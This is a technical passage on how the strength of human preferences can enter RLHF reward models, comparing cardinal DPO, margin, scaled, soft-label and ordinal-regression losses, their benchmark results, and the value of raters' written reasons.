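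Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for reasoning. Backtracking, in which a model checks and corrects its own steps, wastes time on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater. It chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. The result fits their account, but no human judged these answers and the test included no numerical scores.

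Their paper strengthens the case that comparisons alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that every comparison needs a number. They cite a voting rule that keeps the ratio below a fixed constant with only about log² m numerical judgments. A developer might collect these by having raters flag especially bad responses or say how much better one response is in a few of the comparisons.

Research on groups of users is mixed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly argues that populations with very different welfare at stake can produce identical comparisons. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that RLHF serves the average user better than earlier worst-case results suggested, provided that the developer limits extreme rewards. That makes the problem less worrying in practice but does not affect Whitfill and Slocum's proof.

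### Putting a price on an improvement

To weigh gains against losses, a developer needs a scale on which a difference of 5 is worth five differences of 1. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't meet this standard, because its steps may be uneven. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) therefore models strength labels as ordered categories rather than amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum use money instead. Economists have long measured how much people value something by their willingness to pay, the most they would give to have it. Here, the rater ranks the better response first and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. A five-dollar improvement is then five times as large as a one-dollar improvement, as long as every extra dollar is worth the same to the rater.

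The reward model learns to predict these amounts. If w is the rater's willingness to pay to move from response y to response y′, training minimises the squared error

loss = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

The DPO version, which Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal DPO, replaces each reward with its expression in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

loss = (β log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − w)²

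At the start of training, π equals π₀ and both logarithms are zero. Each pair's weight in the gradient is then proportional to w, so a pair with w = 5 gets 25 times the weight of a pair with w = 0.2. In ordinary DPO, all pairs start with the same weight. The squared error is also smallest when the gap equals w, so widening the gap beyond that raises the loss, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling. An earlier method called REBEL uses the same kind of regression, but gets its values of w from a reward model fitted to binary choices.

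Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the fitted reward always finds the developer's best feasible model if the data include the amount by which one response is better than the other, for every prompt and every pair of responses. The proof assumes that these amounts are the developer's own values. In practice, the amounts come from hired raters, who have to imagine what an answer to somebody else's question would be worth.

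The raters also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. If raters overstate every amount by the same factor, the ranking of models doesn't change. Uneven exaggeration could change it. For example, raters who don't have to pay may overstate the value of medical accuracy but be realistic about spelling.

Raters can back their judgments with real money, at least when they are judging whole assistants. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then pick one assistant at random and compare the bid with a cost price that the bid can't influence. Someone who bids $8 when the price is $3 pays $3, and someone who bids $3 when it is $4 doesn't buy. Bidding too low risks missing a good deal and bidding too high risks overpaying, so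 participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Running such a sale for each of thousands of single responses would be hard.

### The CardinalPrefs dataset

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments and released them as CardinalPrefs. The prompts and responses come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Some of the five raters were undergraduates, and the others were freelancers with experience of labelling model outputs. They earned about $15 an hour and reported that choosing a winner and giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing a winner alone. If their estimates are right, recording amounts adds little to the cost of labelling.

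It is harder to say whether these amounts are reliable. Only one rater judged the amount for each training example. On a small separate set, the raters' judgments agreed about 67% of the time. That is similar to how often raters in other projects agree on the winner, but it doesn't show how closely these raters agreed on amounts. They also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would write.

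The dataset also combines amounts in dollars with amounts measured against a reference improvement worth 1. A dollar is also worth less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. Because each example has only one rater, this assumes that every rater's batch of prompts matters about equally.

As a first check on quality, they plotted the amounts and found that the distribution was more tightly peaked than the logistic curve they associate with the Bradley-Terry model. They count this as evidence against the model, but it is weak because the Bradley-Terry curve describes repeated choices about a single pair, and amounts pooled from thousands of different pairs need not follow it.

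They also trained one model with each method and compared the reward differences each model implied with new stated amounts. Cardinal DPO's squared error was 56% lower than the other method's. Part of that advantage may come from predicting smaller differences, because a model that predicted no difference for any pair would have half the squared error of one whose predictions were as large as the real amounts but unrelated to them.

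### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum ran the most direct test of whether stated amounts help to choose between whole models. They made two models differ on only three prompts, so that a rater could judge each model as a whole. Raters picked the better response to each prompt, stated an amount and then said which model they preferred. The researchers used DPO and cardinal DPO to find the best mixture of the two models, and counted a method as right if it put more weight on the model the rater preferred.

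Cardinal DPO was right in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. They chose differently in only 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. The total exceeds 48 because either choice counts as right when the rater is indifferent, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

That result is clear, but it covers only the narrow question of whether people's overall choice follows the sum of the amounts they have just stated. Someone who has written a large number next to one prompt may feel bound to choose the model that won on that prompt. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it looked promising, so the measured gap may be somewhat too large.

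In the second experiment, a reward model took the place of the human and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only the winner. The researchers used each method to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, and scored its new answers with a reward model. Cardinal DPO's average gain in reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. It gained most on pairs with a large difference in score. This shows how valuable amounts can be when they contain no error, though amounts from human raters can be expected to contain some.

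The third experiment repeated the training with the amounts people gave in CardinalPrefs. All figures in the table are percentages. The first five rows show how often the trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the label, for all pairs or for the named subset.

| | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| All pairs, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
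| All pairs, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Style differences only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

With equal weights, both methods did little better than chance. Cardinal DPO's advantage appears when important pairs count for more, as expected from the argument. Weighting by willingness to pay favours Cardinal DPO, which was trained on it, so the third row, where the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged importance, is the fairer test. Cardinal DPO leads by 3 points there, but both methods score below 50%.

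Ordinary DPO was ahead by 11 points on style. Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that it spends effort on unimportant matters, though a developer whose users care about style might disagree. The two style scores are what six and five correct answers out of nine would give, so the sample may have been tiny.

Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Cardinal DPO won about 55% more often than DPO, but the absolute gain was small because both models lost more than nine times in ten. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

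The results also depend heavily on β, the setting that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, accuracy with equal weights was 50% for DPO and 65% for cardinal DPO. At 0.25, both scored 34%, far worse than guessing. Cardinal DPO never did worse than DPO on the first three measures, which is encouraging, but results this sensitive to β are hard to judge from a single table.

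### Measuring strength without money

Choices between lotteries offer a way around the theorem that doesn't involve money. Skalse and colleagues prove that these choices reveal the relative sizes of rewards. If a developer is indifferent between fixing a typo for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of fixing a medical error, then fixing the medical error must matter 500 times as much. Each answer is still only a choice between two options, but the theorem rules out relying only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as a subject for future work.

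Another possibility is to rank comparisons by strength of preference, without scoring how strong each one is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) agree that binary choices lose preference strength, but they doubt that raters can put reliable numbers on it. Their method ranks comparisons by a sign of strength, usually within a single rater's work, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences in reward. Under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine the relative sizes of the differences.

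The team tried several measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and marked their preference as clear or slight. It tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Using the raters' stated strength improved the score by 0.6 points over the Bradley-Terry model, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using the agreement among the four raters improved it by 3 points.

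This is awkward for Whitfill and Slocum, who consider agreement a poor guide to importance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reported strength is noisy. A choice between "clear" and "slight" is also much cruder than a price. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the right response to each prompt, so it can't show whether the model would make better trade-offs between prompts.

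## How graded scores enter the reward model, and what they gain

Cardinal DPO requires a number for how much better one response is than the other in every comparison. Most datasets have only labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", so developers have to decide how each label should affect the reward. They have tried several methods, and the choice of method can determine which of two responses gets the higher reward.

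### Predicting each response's score

One method leaves comparisons aside. Raters score each response separately, and the reward model learns to predict the score s by regression, which minimises the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Fitting the scores with squared error treats them as cardinal and assumes that a 3 from one rater means the same as a 3 from another. The model has to learn the level of each score as well as the gap between two scores. Suppose raters gave two responses a 4 and a 1. Predictions of 3 and 2 give a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, while predictions of 2 and 1 give 4 + 0 = 4, although the predicted gap is 1 both times.

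Training a reward model to predict graded scores gives its rewards a fixed meaning. In the regression models that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, a reward near 4 means perfectly helpful and a reward near 0 means not helpful, so a developer can throw out every training example below a chosen score. A developer can't do this with Bradley-Terry rewards. The team's best Bradley-Terry model gave test responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

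### Strength as a margin, a weight or a probability

The other methods start from a comparison of two responses. Let Δ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let m be the rater's label, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), does not use m.

Margin Bradley-Terry, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, puts the strength inside the logistic function:

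loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The margin loss assumes that each label stands for a fixed distance in reward. When the reward gap between the two responses equals the margin, the loss is still 0.69, the same as the plain loss at a gap of zero. A "much better" pair, which has a margin of 3, therefore keeps influencing training until its gap is well beyond 3.

Wang and colleagues proposed moving the strength outside, which gives Scaled Bradley-Terry:

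loss = −m log σ(Δ)

This has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the dataset three times. It treats the pair as three times as important as a "slightly better" one, without specifying how far apart the rewards for its two responses should be.

Soft labels turn the strength into a probability p that the chosen response really is the better one:

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

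In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Amirhossein Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four levels of strength. They credit the method to Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models and mention *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), by Shang Liu and colleagues, as another example.

The table gives the loss at four reward gaps for a pair that a rater marked "much better", so m is 3 and the soft label is 0.95. The last column gives the slope at a gap of 1, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens. The steeper the slope, the harder training pushes the two rewards apart.

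| Loss | Gap −1 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 6 | Slope at gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | 3.94 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.81 |
| Soft label | 1.26 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

At a gap of 1, the model already ranks the pair correctly, but less firmly than the rater did. The margin and scaled losses both have gradients about three times as large as the plain loss. Once the gap reaches 3, the scaled loss has almost vanished, but the margin loss has not.

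Only the soft label has a loss that rises again if the gap Δ grows too wide. With a label of 0.95, the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) equals 0.95, which is a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Labels of 0.85 and 0.75 set target gaps of about 1.7 and 1.1. For a single pair, the scaled loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as the plain loss does, and the weight matters only when the model can't rank every pair correctly.

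The soft label gives a smaller slope than the plain loss, even on a pair with the strongest label. Soft labels work by reducing the slope for weaker pairs even more. At a gap of 1, a "slightly better" pair with a soft label of 0.75 has a slope of only 0.02, a tenth of the slope for the "much better" pair.

Wang and colleagues prefer scaling to margins partly because of how each treats mistakes. If the model scores the rejected response 3 points higher when a rater found the chosen one much better, the scaled loss is 9.1 and the margin loss is 6.0. They also worry that a margin loss of 2.13 on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model away from correct rankings. But the margin loss pushes that pair's gap in the right direction, so the only harm might be to the ranking of other pairs as the model widens this gap.

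Scaling may also reduce the effect of careless labels. Wang and colleagues expect raters to make more mistakes when two responses are close, and scaling gives these pairs the least weight.

### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

All three methods require someone to guess numbers, such as a margin of 3 or a probability of 0.95 for "much better." Afsharrad and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose these numbers, because the losses don't model how a rater chooses a label. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns such numbers from the data.

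The method models the rater as perceiving the reward gap Δ with some random error and then reporting which interval the perceived gap falls into. With seven labels, from "B much better" through "about the same" to "A much better", six thresholds separate the intervals. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the chance that the perceived gap falls below a threshold t is σ(t − Δ), and the chance of each label is the difference between the values at the two ends of its interval.

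Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the model scores A 1 point higher than B. From the lowest threshold to the highest, σ(t − 1) is 0.018, 0.076, 0.182, 0.378, 0.622 and 0.881. Put 0 before these values and 1 after them, and subtracting each value from the next gives the probability of every label.

| Label | Interval for the perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | below −3 | 0.018 |
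| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.058 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.258 |
| A much better | above 3 | 0.119 |

The training loss in ordinal regression is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's label. For "A much better" it is −log 0.119, or 2.13, the same as the margin loss, because the two formulas are identical for the top label when the margin equals the highest threshold. They differ for the labels in between, where only the ordinal loss penalises a reward model for exaggerating a small preference. If a rater marked a pair "slightly better" and the model predicts a gap of 6, the ordinal loss is about 5, while the margin loss with m = 1 is below 0.01.

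Afsharrad and colleagues suggest two ways to turn a gap into a predicted label, and wrongly describe them as equivalent. One takes the interval that contains the gap, and the other takes the most probable label. In the table, the gap of 1 lies in the interval for "slightly better", but "better" is more probable because its interval is wider.

When the thresholds are learned, the rewards and thresholds can grow without limit. If the model places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by ten raises the probability of each label and lowers the loss. For example, a gap of 1 between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 gives its label a probability of 0.245, while a gap of 10 between 5 and 15 gives it 0.987. To limit this growth, the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The developer still has to choose λ, and the best value varied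 with the model and the dataset, but choosing one value is an improvement over guessing several.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested three versions. The symmetric version makes the thresholds for B mirror those for A, because swapping the two responses should reverse the label. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds separately. The third, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. As printed, its formula assigns the same loss to "about the same" as to "slightly better" in one direction. If the team's code follows the formula, this version would be at a disadvantage.

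### The five raters under each loss

The question about whether the father should stop driving shows how much the choice of loss affects the fitted reward. Three raters found A slightly better and two found B much better. For each loss, the table gives the reward lead for A that best fits all five judgments. Margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95, and the thresholds are the ones just used.

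| Loss | Best-fitting lead for A |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.41 |
| Margin | 0.40 |
| Soft label | −0.12 |
| Ordinal regression | −0.51 |
| Scaled | −0.69 |

A wins under the plain loss because more raters chose it. It also wins under the margin loss, even though that loss uses the strength of each preference, because the slope of −log σ never exceeds 1. A large margin brings a dissenter's influence close to that limit but not past it, so three mild votes can still balance two strong ones. Scaling triples the limit, and B wins comfortably.

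A developer who adopts margins to give strong minorities more weight may therefore see little effect. None of these losses would help B after NVIDIA's filter, because the filter discards both dissenters' ratings.

### The matched comparison of 2024

Wang and colleagues were the first to directly compare regression and Bradley-Terry models on the same prompts and responses. They could do this because HelpSteer2 has both scores and comparisons. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

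| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and scaling performed about equally well, and both beat the plain loss. Adding a margin brought no overall improvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether a developer collects scores or comparisons, as long as training uses the strength of the preference. The margin result does not fit that conclusion well, because margins also use preference strength.

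Using both kinds of data worked best. Of the three pairwise losses, only the scaled loss improved on the regression model it started from. The order also mattered, because a regression model that started from one trained with the scaled loss reached only 92.2. The preference labels have a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, but the direct comparisons seem to add something. When the second stage used comparisons derived from the helpfulness scores instead, it scored 92.9, which was no gain. Moving the combined model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them raised its score to 94.1, which put it first among more than 140 models on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

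These differences are small, and the standard error of a score near 92% on 2,985 pairs is about half a point. Each result is also the best of up to twelve, because the team tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four checkpoints of each run and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This inflates every method's reported score, especially for methods whose results vary most between checkpoints. The training data also differed, since regression used scores for about 10,000 prompts, while filtering left 6,766 pairs for the other losses.

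### The 2026 comparison of ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their three ordinal versions against margins, scaling and soft labels. They trained three smaller language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They then tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which also checks whether style misleads a reward model. Each method therefore has six average scores per benchmark. The first two columns of the table give the mean of those six for each benchmark, and the last column counts how many of the twelve averages were highest for that method.

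| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Averages led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric version is the best method overall, but its lead is uneven. It had the highest average in three of six comparisons on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. With Mistral-7B, it scored lower than scaling on RewardBench whichever dataset the team used. Within the categories that make up the averages, it had the highest score outright in 28 of 66 cases and tied for highest in one more. That is less than half, but far more than the 11 expected for each method if all six were equally good.

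On average, it beats the best older method by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. These results don't include plain Bradley-Terry, so we can't tell from them how much any of the six methods gains by using strength at all.

A separate analysis of how badly models err does include the plain loss. On RewardBench, a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 with the plain loss ranked 433 pairs wrongly, compared with 282 for one trained with symmetric ordinal regression. On the pairs each got wrong, the plain-loss model scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average, and the ordinal model by 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues call this an 87% reduction in severity.

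The first finding is stronger, because the second compares numbers on different scales. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards within a few points of zero, but nothing limits the plain model's rewards. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by seven would make its errors look just as mild without changing any ranking. A fair comparison would measure each model's errors against its own typical reward gap. Some of the improvement may still be real, because under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 3.8 amounts to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. The error count also implies an accuracy of 90.6% (282 of 2,985 pairs wrong), but the average in the main results is 84.3% for the same combination of model, data and loss. Averaging over categories probably explains only part of the difference, so the analysis may have used another checkpoint.

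Ordinal regression can also predict the label itself. On HelpSteer3's validation data, the symmetric version predicted the exact label about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On HelpSteer2's test set, those figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. HelpSteer3 is larger and defines strength more precisely, so its labels are probably easier to learn. The model also overfitted on HelpSteer2, where it predicted 60.2% of its training labels exactly.

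Always answering "about the same" in the HelpSteer2 comparisons would be exactly right about 22% of the time, the share of labels that are zero. It would be within one level about 55% of the time, because another 33% of labels are one level from zero. The ordinal model beats this baseline, though not by a wide margin on exact labels.

Models trained with the older losses do worse than the guess. Afsharrad and colleagues froze these models and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps so that they could predict labels. The predictions were within one level of the correct label for 37% to 49% of test pairs. They conclude that the thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards. A simpler explanation is that they fitted the thresholds on the training pairs, where an overfitted model has much wider gaps than on new pairs. The margin model's figure fell from 78% on the training pairs to 49%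 on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on pairs kept out of training would be a fairer test.

### What the noise tests measure

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the symmetric version on deliberately damaged labels. They moved a share of the labels one level up or down at random in one test, and replaced a share with labels drawn at random from all seven levels in the other. The figures are RewardBench averages, and training on the undamaged data gave 84.3.

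| Share of labels damaged | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The first kind of damage moves each label up or down with equal probability, so the errors cancel out on average. The team calls this damage systematic and takes it to represent raters who consistently misjudge strength. But the test does not cover a rater like Lena, whose scale is uneven in the same way every time, because her errors would not cancel.

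Moving a label by one level also never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" can become "better" or "about the same". The test therefore changes the strength of the preferences but keeps the direction of most of them, and the model trained entirely on such labels scored as well as the one trained on clean labels. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could equally mean that the exact strength contributes little to a RewardBench score, which depends only on ranking two responses correctly.

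The first column also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Damaging the last quarter of the labels appears to improve the model by nearly four points, which is unlikely to be a real effect. All the experiments used a single random seed, and this change is twice the symmetric version's average lead over scaling.

### Margins without a strength rating

Three further methods obtain something like strength without asking raters to grade a comparison. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask the annotator to look at two comparisons and decide which preference is the stronger. If A's advantage over B is greater than C's advantage over D, the model should leave a larger gap between A and B. The loss uses the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

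loss = −log σ(Δ(stronger) − Δ(weaker))

If the two gaps are 1 and 0.4, for example, the loss is −log σ(0.6), or 0.44. Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number because the model could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking that gap or even reversing the weaker preference. Like ResponseRank, the method uses only the order of preference strengths. The experiments applied it to DPO, with labels from machine scores or from the language model GPT-4.1, so they do not show that people can make such judgments reliably.

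*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes what the reward model outputs. Instead of one number, the model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, which it reads off the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is the chance that a score drawn from the first distribution exceeds a score drawn from the second:

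P(chosen wins) = Σₛ p(chosen scores s) × p(rejected scores below s)

Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to score 5 or 7 and the rejected one 3 or 5. The chosen response scores higher in three of the four combinations and ties in the other, so its probability of scoring higher is 0.75. Training raises this probability and needs only to know which response in each pair was preferred. A score distribution can have two peaks, so in principle it could represent a response that some people love and others dislike, but the final reward is the distribution's average, which hides this disagreement.

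Raters can add a coarse grade for each response, and training then pushes the model to concentrate its probability on scores of 1 to 3 for "bad", 4 to 6 for "normal" or 7 to 9 for "good". On role-playing dialogues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 with plain Bradley-Terry, 64.2 with a margin, 64.3 with the distribution and 65.4 with the distribution and grades. When the training data also included ungraded general comparisons, the four scores were 66.3, 67.9, 68.1 and 70.2. In a separate test with a 32-billion-parameter model, returning to the plain loss lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On general data, where an AI model assigned the grades and people made simple corrections, adding grades changed the overall average by less than one point in either direction, so grades seem to help when people assign them with care.

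The third method uses no grades. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for role-playing and bases the margin on how natural the model itself rates each response, measured as the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. When the chosen response is more probable, the model must leave a larger gap between the two rewards. When the rejected response is more probable, the margin is negative and the pair has less influence, which is appropriate if the label is wrong.

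Agreement with human judges on how consistently a character behaved was 56.5% with plain Bradley-Terry and 65.0% with this margin. It rose to 68.6% with a second training task that maintained the model's ability to write dialogue. For how attractive the character was, the three figures were 55.1%, 61.5% and 66.4%. These gains are much larger than any from raters' strength labels, but the plain models started barely above chance, and the gains did not come from raters' judgments of strength.

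### Why the ranking of methods changes

In 2024, scaling beat margins by more than a point on RewardBench. In the 2026 results, scaling has a similar lead on that benchmark, but margins are ahead on RM-Bench. Soft labels have the worst mean on both benchmarks, yet they give the best result of all for one model, Zephyr-7B trained on HelpSteer2. The differences are small and come from single runs, so some of this is chance. Decisions about the data can matter as much as the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues restored the outlying ratings and contested tasks they had filtered out, the score of their best combination fell from 93.7 to 92.3, a larger change than the difference between scaling and the plain loss.

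The two studies also trained for different lengths of time. Wang and colleagues made one pass through their comparisons because they found that a second caused overfitting. Afsharrad and colleagues made eight passes and chose the checkpoint that did best on validation pairs. Long training should suit a loss that stops widening the reward gap at some point, so it may have helped ordinal regression. It can't fully explain that method's results, because soft labels also limit the gap.

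The largest reversal depends on what the test measures. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with several forms of DPO. For each trained model, they measured accuracy, which is how often its implied rewards ranked new pairs correctly, and how often a separate reward model scored its answers above those of a model trained with plain DPO. They ran the comparison on the full UltraFeedback dataset, where machine scores supply the preference strengths, and on 5,000 of its pairs, where GPT-4.1 labeled which of two preferences was stronger.

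| Form of DPO | Accuracy, full data | Win rate, full data | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2 | | 62.8 | |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Margin from scores | 71.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Scaled by scores | 72.1 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Stronger-preference labels | 71.1 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

With 5,000 pairs, scaling has the highest accuracy but the lowest win rate, while the margin from scores has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest win rate. Which of the two methods looks better therefore depends on the measure used. Each average comes from six runs, so chance is a less likely explanation for these results than for those of the other studies.

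One possible reason is that a margin makes DPO move the language model further from its starting point, because in DPO a wider reward gap means a larger change in the model's probabilities. A lower β would have a similar effect. If this is the reason, part of the gain from margins does not depend on how strongly raters preferred one answer. The fixed margin of 1, which is the same for every pair, also beat plain DPO in both tests. The effect on answers may disappear with larger models or better tuning. When Wang and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model with plain, margin and scaled DPO, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with error bars of nearly three points.

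Chittepu and colleagues tested whether the strength labels themselves help by replacing them with random ones in two versions of their method and keeping everything else the same. The version in the table paired preferences at random, and its accuracy and win rate both fell with random labels. The other version compared every preference with two weaker ones. With the real labels, it reached 80.0% accuracy on the full data, eight points above any other form of DPO. With random labels, its win rate fell but its accuracy rose slightly, so the eight-point accuracy gain came from how the team chose the pairs.

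## The case for using raters' written reasons

A strength rating shows how much better a rater found one response, but not why. In the example of the father who should perhaps stop driving, only the comments show whether the two dissenters object to the false claim about insurance or to going to his doctor first.

### What a comment adds

A binary label carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on NVIDIA's six-point scale carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A model can guess a binary label correctly half the time, so a right answer is weak evidence of understanding. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models critique and then judge pairs of responses from HelpSteer3. For three of the models, 26% to 44% of correct verdicts came with a critique that didn't match the human raters' reasons. This mismatch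 is why some developers now train reward models on the reasons as well.

The dissenter who writes "A is wrong about the insurance" gives the developer information that a score of −3 doesn't include. The developer learns that accuracy decided the rating and that the problem is in the part about insurance. The comment also suggests a fix, since even this rater might prefer A without that one false statement.

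Developers can also learn from comments that a rater misread the task. If a rater marks B down because it "doesn't say how to report him to the licensing office", the developer can see that the rater was judging B as an answer to a different question. When a dissenter objects that the father "is an adult", the developer can see which standard the rater applied. Developers can use such remarks to separate disagreements over facts from disagreements over values.

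Without comments, the reward model has to infer all this from the labels. A and B differ in length, layout, tone and advice as well as in the claim about insurance, and any of these could explain why a rater chose B. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) calls this the credit-assignment problem, in which the model is given the label but must infer which part of the example accounts for it. Enough pairs can solve the problem if the features vary independently. But if longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the model may learn to reward length.

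### Whether asking for reasons improves the labels

A written reason might be worth collecting even if nobody reads it, because raters who must justify a choice may think harder about it. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers rated how relevant 700 web pages were to a search. In one version of the task they gave only a rating, and in the other they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The study collected five judgments per page in each version and compared them with existing expert judgments, ignoring the copied sentences.

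| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The single-worker figures are hard to reconcile with the others. A kappa of 0.61 means two workers agreed on at least 80% of pages. If the majority of five was also right on 86% of pages, the average worker must have been right at least 73% of the time. The figures for the version with excerpts have the same problem, so the six-point gain for five workers is probably more reliable than the fifteen-point gain for one.

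McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes as much effort as doing the task honestly, and that workers who know others can check their reasons are less tempted to cheat. But workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and both versions of this task paid five cents. Careless workers may have avoided the version that required an excerpt. That would also improve the labels, but a developer who already screens raters would benefit less from it.

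*ER-Test* (2022) found no such improvement. Kappa was 0.74 among workers who gave only labels and 0.70 among those who also explained them. The researchers had removed workers who submitted low-effort answers, so there was less carelessness for written explanations to correct.

Neither experiment tested free-form comments on two chatbot responses, where there is often no expert answer to check against. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference data can't settle the question either, because Wang and colleagues asked every rater for a justification, so there is no comparison group without one.

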